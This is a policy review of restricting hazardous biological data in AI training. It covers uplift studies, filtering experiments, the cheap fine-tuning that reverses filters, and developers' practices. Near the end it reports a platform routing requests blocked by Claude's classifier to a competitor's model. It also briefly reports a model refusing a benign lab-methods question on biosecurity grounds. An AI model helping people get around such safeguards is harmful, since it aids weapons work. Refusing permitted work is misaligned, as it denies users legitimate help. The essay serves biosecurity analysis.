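# Restricting dual-use biological knowledge in AI training, from think-tank debate to government policy

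## What would it mean to restrict biological knowledge in AI training?

Supporters of restricting biological knowledge in AI training want scientists, database hosts and AI developers to keep a small, hazardous part of biological data away from AI models, so that the models do not become good at helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. The proposal comes from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls of this kind at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where geneticists debated the safety of their early work on recombinant DNA. Governments have to decide whether to make rules about this data or leave the matter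 to scientists and companies.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the training data well. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that what a model can do afterwards stays close to what those data contained, so a model trained on few virus sequences will be poor at predicting or designing viruses. They acknowledge that the proposal rests on this assumption and ask for experiments to test it. An obvious weakness is that models can often infer harmful information from related material that stayed in the data, as Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

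### Dual-use knowledge, and why biology

Dual-use knowledge is information that serves legitimate science but could also help someone cause serious harm. Measurements of how a virus evades the immune system, for instance, help people design vaccines but could also help someone make a virus that evades immunity. The term could apply to most of biology, which has some conceivable misuse, but the proposed restrictions are much narrower. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted.

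Nuclear physics and computer security also involve dual-use knowledge, but biology dominates this debate, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain why by comparing the three. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is expensive to produce and leaves traces that inspectors can look for. Biology has no clear equivalent, because many agents occur in nature and the equipment for working with them has widespread legitimate uses. A cyberattack can do great damage, but a biological agent copies itself, so one release could spread through a whole population. When materials are this hard to control, preventing an attack depends more on whether attackers lack the necessary know-how, and that lack has sometimes stopped them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientifically trained members, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. The Belfer authors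 attribute the failure to specific gaps in the cult's knowledge that current AI systems could plausibly have filled.

### Novices and experts

Policy writers measure the danger by "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with an AI system and what the same person could do with only the internet, textbooks and their own prior training. Worries about uplift come in two forms, which call for different remedies.

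One concern is that a model will help a novice follow methods that experts already know. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, had teams write plans for biological attacks with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call that finding dated, which seems fair, since the study used models from late 2023. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

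*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory, and concludes that a model's strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much it helps with laboratory work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments and that written instructions convey badly. However, a trial of mid-2025 models cannot show how much later models help. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, judged that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use biological or chemical weapons.

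The other worry is that a model will help an expert design something new. A state weapons programme can already hire specialists and read the literature, so easier access to information adds little. AI would matter more if it let such a programme make something more dangerous than it otherwise could. Researchers call a model's ability a "capability of concern" if it could enable large-scale biological harm. A standard example is the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which a biological model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first case of AI design at the scale of a whole genome. That virus infects bacteria, not people. Someone must also synthesise and test a design before it becomes a working agent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial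 Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that it may not be viable.

Novices and experts are the ends of a range. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) places experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to bridge the gaps between disciplines, in the middle. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects groups with some scientific background but no frontier expertise to gain the most uplift in the near term.

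The worries about novices and experts concern different material. A novice needs explanations, methods and troubleshooting advice, which would remain available in papers, manuals and web pages even if one model weren't trained on them. An expert designing something new would gain more from functional data, which link a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as how well it spreads. Producing functional data takes expensive, skilled laboratory work, so a rule has some chance of covering new datasets before they circulate. Even that may not be enough, because several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, as Bloomfield and colleagues concede.

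### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can do many tasks and learns mostly from text, images and code. It learns biology from textbooks, articles and online discussion. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biology. For example, Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), and ESM3 learned from data on 2.78 billion proteins. The internal design of these models can closely resemble that of language models. Researchers found that systems built to learn patterns in human language could also learn patterns in genetic sequences.

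Companies mostly run the leading general-purpose models on their own computers, where they can monitor what people ask. Biological models are typically smaller and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Users can also fine-tune these models, training them further on a smaller set of data, which can restore what the developer left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

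General-purpose models mainly raise the worry about novices and biological models the worry about experts, but this distinction is becoming less clear. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, draws a similar distinction in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, where the concern behind the data proposals is with models of DNA and not with off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, can now operate biological models for users who could not have run them alone. General-purpose models have also become useful to experts. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026, pairs of generalist biologists working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 produced laboratory protocols that expert graders rated as comparable to or better than those of specialist teams. On one task, they finished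 in about sixteen hours what the graders thought might otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. A policy that covered only one kind of model would therefore miss part of both risks.

### Four places to hold knowledge back

Biological knowledge passes through several hands on its way to the user of an AI model, and a restriction can apply at each transfer.

The earliest chances to restrict biological knowledge come when research is funded, before the data exist, and shortly after, when it is published. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways, such as greater transmissibility, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy binds researchers who receive or apply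 for federal life-science funds, their institutions, and the agencies that fund them. It only invites journals to consider stricter review. The prohibition does not cover in silico research, which is done wholly by computer and without living material, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy does apply once researchers propose to make the agent they have designed. This gap means that a laboratory could lose its grant for an experiment while a team could train a model on existing data about similar agents without penalty.

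Data access controls are rules that funders or database hosts apply to decide who may obtain a dataset. They are already common in medical privacy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, has committees of its own employees who screen requests for human genetic data. Scientists complain that these committees can take months and that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. A stricter arrangement is the trusted research environment, in which approved users bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues propose matching such controls to five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, which would set how tightly a host must guard each type of pathogen dataset. Their rules would cover only newly created data, since no host can recall a dataset that has already spread across the internet.

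Training data filtering means removing chosen material from a dataset before training a model on it, even if the developer obtained that material lawfully. The developers of Evo 2, for example, removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because later protections are often cheap to undo. But filtering can be undone too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored the lost performance of even their largest models for about 80 dollars of computing. Filtering limits only the model of the developer who does it, whereas an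 access control at the database affects every developer who would have used the data, including those who would never have filtered anything.

Once a model has learned biological knowledge in training, its developer can control only who uses the model and what it will answer. Managed access means giving an AI tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners for biodefence and public health work, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. For models on general release, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. These controls require someone to decide which biology is dangerous and which is ordinary. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*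 (2026), the testing group SecureBio sorts 542 test questions into three tiers: topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers, and topics open to everyone.

Developers sometimes misjudge what to restrict. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for analysing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the others, including four open-weight models, answered.

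Only filtering restricts training directly. Limits on funding, publication and database access restrict it indirectly, by changing what data there is to train on, and a model's refusal to answer leaves its training unchanged. For policy, the more important difference is whom each measure binds. Rules on funding, publication and database access bind scientists and data hosts, while rules on filtering, release and model answers bind AI developers. A research agency can influence most academic laboratories through its grants, but it lacks that leverage over AI companies that take no grants. Nucleic acid synthesis screening, which checks orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA and the customers who place them, binds suppliers of genetic material and their buyers, and it restricts materials rather than knowledge.

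### Five stages of government action

Governments can take an interest in an idea long before they require anyone to act on it, and reports of "government action" often conflate the two. It helps to distinguish five stages, each with a precedent in the older regulation of biology.

1. Hearing evidence. Legislators or officials inquire into a problem without committing themselves to a remedy. In 2014 safety failures at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed dozens of employees to live anthrax, and Congress opened an investigation.
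2. Commissioning research. A government asks experts to study the problem and recommend a course. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, did this for gain-of-function experiments in 2016, and the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) cites its recommendations.
3. Issuing guidance. Officials describe good practice, and nobody incurs a penalty for departing from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* gives the example of best-practice guidance for microbiological and biomedical laboratories.
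4. Setting funding conditions. A government requires certain conduct of those who accept its money. The NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids are the backbone of American biosafety policy, yet they apply only to institutions that take NIH grants.
5. Making binding law. A rule applies whether or not a person takes public money, and breaking it carries a legal penalty. The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain dangerous agents and toxins, is of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme.

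A measure's stage depends on whom it binds and what happens to those who ignore it. Despite its severe language, the July 2026 policy on high-risk research belongs at the fourth stage because its main sanction is the loss of federal funds. According to its text, stopping such research at all American institutions would require further legislation. Governments do not always go through the stages in order. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that science funders have often made rules before legislatures did. The NIH, for example, pioneered protections for human research subjects at its own research hospital.

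## What does removing biological data do to a model?

To test whether removing data removes an ability, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset without the hazardous material. They then compare the models on the subject they removed and on the subjects they meant to keep. Some also train the filtered model further to see how much training it takes to restore the lost ability. These experiments mostly measure stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as exam questions on virology, so they can show whether filtering removes an ability but not how much it reduces the danger.

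### How a filter works

A text filter has to find a few hazardous documents among hundreds of millions. Usually a classifier scores each document from 0 to 1 for how hazardous it appears, and the developer removes every document above a chosen threshold.

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones and 20,000 harmless ones about virology. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes 700 hazardous documents and 300 harmless ones, leaving 300 hazardous documents in the collection. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, only 50 hazardous documents remain, but the filter also removes 9,000 harmless ones (false positives). These are less than 1 percent of the collection, so the model's general ability would hardly decline. But if all of them are about virology, the model loses 45 percent of the harmless virology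 documents it could have learned from. The share of all data removed is therefore a poor measure of how much a model loses in a particular science.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced this trade-off when they filtered training data for *Deep Ignorance*. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98 percent of those it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They then had a classifier recheck the flagged documents. For the last phase of training, this cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 percent to 5.0 percent, and a more lenient threshold cut it to 2.0 percent. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

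A classifier that does well in tests may still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several methods on test documents written by a language model. The best method was to give a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A regulator that approved filters by their classifiers' test scores could approve one that doesn't work, and would do better to test the trained model.

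### General-purpose models

Anthropic's best filter had a modest effect. Chen and colleagues removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained medium-sized models from scratch, keeping the number of documents equal. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25 percent, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. That calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model knew so little that the result is weak evidence about capable models. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on ordinary science, prose, code or mathematics.

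O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a larger and more informative experiment. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

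On the 868 questions that remained, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent. The model trained with the keyword list alone scored 35.4 percent, and a model whose last phase of training also used the classifier scored 34.0 percent. In a harder format that never showed the four options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent and the two filtered models scored 24.4 and 26.8 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The average score on general tests was 56.1 percent without filtering, 55.5 percent with the keyword list alone and 57.9 percent with the classifier added. The keyword list alone removed more documents, but most of those extra removals seem to have added little safety.

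However, a filter only affects what a model has memorised. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. A model with web search could find such passages. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passages directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a novice who needs a difficult paper explained. They found that a safeguard applied after training, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, made the models less able to use supplied passages. No combination of defences they tried withstood further training and supplied passages together.

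#### Larger models and imperfect labels

Models have grown much larger since these experiments. Two studies from 2026 found that filtering works better as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them, which discards less harmless text. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about one thirtieth of the training compute when whole documents were removed, and less than one seven-thousandth under the stricter form of token filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering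 slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject, but did not affect scores in more distant subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology among the subjects tested. The paper suggests this is because a small model improves at virology mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model would already have learned that, so more of its further improvement would come from text about virology, which a filtered model never sees.

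This partly answers the objection that models will infer what developers have removed. But the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material it looks up. Today's leading systems are far more capable than any model in these experiments, and they routinely use search tools.

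Both studies also show that filtering depends heavily on correct labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their data and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model then does somewhat worse on other subjects. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, and the filter let that half through. The resulting model did as well on the subjects they had tried to remove as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

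They propose an alternative that is less affected by missing labels. Their method steers knowledge of each hazardous subject into its own small module, which the developer can switch off. In the same half-labelled test, the equivalent figure was 60 percent. The method also produces versions with and without virology from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. This would suit managed access, since a developer could leave the virology module on for vetted laboratories and off for everyone else. The method has not yet been tested on a frontier-scale model, and its designers expect that building it into one would take significant effort.

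#### How long the effect lasts

Filtering lasts longer than safeguards that developers add after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on unrelated text, of the kind that companies do to adapt a model, undid the later safeguards they tested but did not undo the effects of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their strictest filter took 13 times as much further training to reverse as "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

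In absolute terms, the protection is weak. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, but argue that getting the text may be the real obstacle. The documents and questions they used as a harmless stand-in had cost their makers more than 200,000 dollars. A dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how good it would need to be.

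### Biological AI models

Developers of biological models have also filtered their data, but until recently there was little evidence of what this achieved. ESM3's developers trained its public version without a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers showed that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm to its performance elsewhere.

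The evidence on Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, is harder to interpret. Other researchers later trained it further on viral genomes of the kind its developers had excluded, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much ability the filter removed, and it may have removed less than its developers hoped. Scale AI, a data company that studied such models with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's inner layers despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

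#### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, published the missing comparison. They trained 23 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models. This type of model processes a protein as a string of amino acids, its building blocks, and learns to predict the ones that researchers have hidden.

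The full training set held about 49.5 million protein sequences from a public database. The broadest of four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, or 4.8 percent of the sequences. The next removed only the viral proteins (0.9 percent). The two narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (0.3 percent) or humans (0.1 percent). The database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could mostly look up what to remove. This is an advantage over filtering text, where a classifier has to predict what to remove.

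Three tests measured how well the models guessed hidden amino acids, ranked mutations by their laboratory-measured effects, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The table compares a model trained without viral proteins to an unfiltered model of the same size on the first two tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Added error in guessing viral amino acids (nats) | Change in correlation with measured effects of viral mutations |
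|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 (not significant) |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 (not significant) |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 (not significant) |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An added error of 0.173 nats (a unit of information) means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16 percent less probability than the unfiltered model. The broadest filter increased the added error at that size by about half. On the folding test, accuracy for viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

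For this kind of model, leaving viruses out of the training data does little harm to predictions about non-viral proteins. The error in predicting their amino acids changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and predictions of how they fold improved slightly in the two largest models.

The gap grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models' gain was about 36 percent of the unfiltered models' gain, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. Since the filtered models saw no viral proteins, some knowledge of viruses does carry over from the rest of biology.

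#### Which viruses the filter affected

The average for all viruses masks a smaller effect on dangerous human viruses than on other human viruses. Maiwald and colleagues sorted their test proteins into groups, including one for proteins from human viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens. In the models with 650 million parameters, this group accounted for only 5 percent of the total added error, while human viruses not on those lists accounted for 82 percent. The groups differed in size, but the added error per protein was also about five times smaller for the listed pathogens. For influenza A, which had its own group, it was close to zero.

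Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models were better at retroviruses than at any other family, so filtering could reduce their performance most there. In the largest models, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had harmed the prediction of mutations. A filter cannot remove an ability the model would not have had anyway, and ESM-2 predicts viral proteins poorly compared with other protein models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can work, but weak evidence that it works for the pathogens policymakers worry about most.

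Filtering might have a larger effect on a model trained for longer. The researchers stopped training after less than a third of the steps that the original ESM-2 models received, when the gap on viral proteins was still widening. But they trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. They also tested only one model design, and filtering may be less effective for some newer protein models that look up related sequences while they run.

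Comparing broad and narrow filters helps show how much data a rule would need to cover. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter increased the model's error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, and the broadest increased it by 0.161. The broadest filter's effect was about 1.6 times as large, but it removed 42 times as many sequences. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the model got worse mainly on those families. This supports the narrow controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, because research on other viruses would lose little. However, if a family were left off the list by mistake, the filter would do almost nothing to limit the model's capabilities on it.

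#### What it cost to restore the ability

Further training on the removed proteins restored average performance on viruses to the level of an unfiltered model at every model size. The cost rose with model size, but even the most expensive case cost between 47 and 79 dollars. The recovered models became slightly worse at other proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It would have to rise several hundredfold from these levels to be an obstacle for a well-funded group.

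Further training on permitted data also recovered some of the ability to predict viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training predicted them better, so the missing data still mattered. But further training could partly undo a filter even if the removed data were kept secret.

### Filtering and access to data

The figure of about 80 dollars covers computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the data. Leaving that out was reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. If the removed data were not public, someone who wanted to restore the ability would have to steal them, obtain them under false pretences or produce them in a laboratory. Filtering protects only as far as the removed data are hard to get, so its value depends on the access controls that funders and database hosts apply.

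Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalise from other families. They find this somewhat encouraging because, if it holds for other models, controlling the data would limit what developers can build.

Access controls need to be combined with filtering of training data. A laboratory with approved access to a restricted dataset could train a model on it and publish the parameters, and anyone who downloaded them would gain much of what the controls were meant to withhold. A rule on access would have to cover what approved users may train and release, as well as who may see the data.

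Filtering an open-weight model gives much less protection when the data are already public. It stops people who use the model as released, who may include many novices, but someone with modest skills and a small budget can retrain the model on the missing data. Outsiders can't freely retrain a model that a company runs on its own computers. The main weakness of filtering such a model is that users or search tools can supply the missing material in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to its advantage by training its model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a restricted library only when a trusted user is asking.

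All of these studies removed text or sequences, and none removed functional data, which leaves an important gap. Functional data are harder to replace, so the effect of withholding them ought to last longer, but a government that acted on that inference now would be relying on something no one has tested.

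## What do AI developers do without rules?

Congress has passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI, in biology or in general, the Congressional Research Service noted in November 2026. American developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to leave hazardous biology out of training and how much to disclose about that choice. Some teams that build biological models have removed viral data from training and published their reasons. Developers of the leading general-purpose models have written much more about controlling users than about choosing training data.

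### Biological models

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, March 2026), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they planned to release the model openly and did not want to spread the ability to design or alter viruses that cause disease in people. They had made the same exclusion for the first Evo, and this time they also worked with outside experts who had warned that people might misuse that earlier model.

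Brixi and colleagues then tested whether excluding certain viral genomes from Evo 2's training data had worked. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When testers tried to get it to complete viral proteins, it did about as well as random guessing. The team warns that further training for a specific task could get around the exclusion. The exclusion also covers only viruses, and the training data included bacterial genomes.

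The team published the model's parameters, code and full training dataset, so anyone can check these claims by searching the dataset for viruses that should not be there and repeating the tests. But the study by Scale AI and Princeton suggests that tests of a model's predictions and output can miss knowledge that other methods recover.

ESM3's developers removed more kinds of data from their public version. In its model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, they report removing data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the component that describes what a protein does. Anyone can download this version and test it on viral proteins. A poor score would be consistent with the exclusion but would not prove it, because ESM-2 also does poorly on viruses even though its developers did not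 exclude them.

These two teams are exceptions. In the survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only about eleven tools had any safeguard, and a safeguard doesn't have to involve training data. For example, *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the public web server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins.

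Other teams build models specifically for viruses, which could help public health researchers understand newly discovered viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces one such model, LucaVirus, and cites biosafety as one reason the ESM and Evo models have had limited use in virology. One team's exclusion can thus leave a gap that another team has good scientific reasons to fill.

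Some developers of viral models publish their own risk assessments, but their arguments are open to question. The team behind Protein Set Transformer, which analyses viral genomes, judged the risk low partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans, reasoning that so few probably had little influence on the model. But Maiwald and colleagues found with their narrowest filter that a small share of the training data can matter.

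*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* offers a different defence of two models trained on data from human pathogens, arguing that they analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. This makes them less useful for writing a whole genome. However, predicting which variants of a virus would spread better is also a capability of concern, and a model can do that without generating sequences.

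### General-purpose models

In the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Anyone can download the models and test them on biology. But OpenAI published neither the training data nor an unfiltered version for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the filtering made.

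Anthropic has published experiments on filtering training data, including those of Chen and colleagues, but these used other models and do not show what data Claude was trained on. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic lists its defences against the production of known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, monitoring, access limits and protection of the model's parameters from theft, all of which apply after training.

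Google's approach looks similar. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes four steps for making models such as Gemini safe: identifying possible threats, testing models against them, adding safeguards and monitoring use. It does not mention excluding biological data from training, but "safeguards" could include filtering, so Google may still exclude some.

The July 2026 commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model might be able to do if they cannot inspect its training data. Publishing the model's parameters only partly solves this problem, because users can then test the model but still cannot see the data.

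A further complication for the leading Chinese open-weight models is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers as well as on documents. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of covertly distilling Claude. According to Anthropic, distillation can help a model achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and bases the claim on its own research. If it is right, a developer could filter its documents carefully and still recover some of the ability from another company's model.

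### A test for protein sequences

Outsiders can sometimes infer from a model's behavior what its developer trained it on. In November 2026, Tu tried this on 22 language models in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*.

A general-purpose model may do well on a famous protein because its training data included articles about it. To rule this out, Tu chose 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). They belonged to 167 families of unknown function, none with more than three papers. Tu gave each model the beginning of a protein and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first. Tu then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. A model can get some answers right on either version by predicting common amino acids, so the difference between the two scores measures what it has learned about the order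 of amino acids in real proteins.

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54 percent of the time on real proteins and 9 percent on shuffled ones. The table gives this difference for selected general-purpose models and for two protein language models that Tu tested for comparison.

| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein model) | 32.5 |
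| ProtGPT3-10B (protein model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.4 |

No other general-purpose developer's model scored above 2.9 points. Two further results support Tu's conclusion that Claude's ability comes from training on sequences. The recent Claude models did better on protein families with more known members, as protein language models do. They could also predict 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after their training data ended, so they had not memorised the answers. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic promotes Claude as a tool for designing medicines, so it has an obvious reason to want this ability.

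However, the test provides no direct evidence about dangerous data. The main set contained no viral proteins and no known toxins, so Anthropic could have removed all of those from Claude's training data and still got the same result. A test on viral proteins would be more informative, though a low score might only mean that viruses are harder to predict.

A score near zero also does not show that a developer was being careful, since the developer may have seen no reason to train a chatbot on protein databases. A model that has not learned from large numbers of protein sequences can still be useful for protein work, presumably because its training data includes so much text about proteins. Tu cites an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of a human protein as well as ESM-2 did.

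The result makes it even harder for policymakers to separate general-purpose models from biological ones. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model Tu tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models such as ESM-2, which normally use the amino acids on both sides of a gap, but Fable 5.2 also beat the 34.6 points they score that way. A rule limited to models trained mainly on biological data would not cover Fable 5.2. A filter designed to find hazardous articles might also miss raw sequences, which contain no text describing their function.

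### How well controls on users work

If companies rely mainly on controls after training, they need to work against determined users. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is the best public evidence on this. It describes five cases of scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions to use Claude for research that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot verify much of the account. However, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed the report before publication, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

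In one case, a platform serving dozens of life scientists disguised their location. Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to research how to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developers then arranged for a competitor's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

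The classifiers did better against a researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals, restricting the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company believes these models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning.

Anthropic's safeguards did little in the other three cases. One user used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The research aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes to remove for that purpose could also help someone strengthen one. Two researchers working on toxins met little resistance because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and because much of their work had plausible medical uses.

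Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only to trusted users. That may be right, but these scientists had already evaded the company's access controls, so managed access would need much stronger checks on users' identity and purpose.

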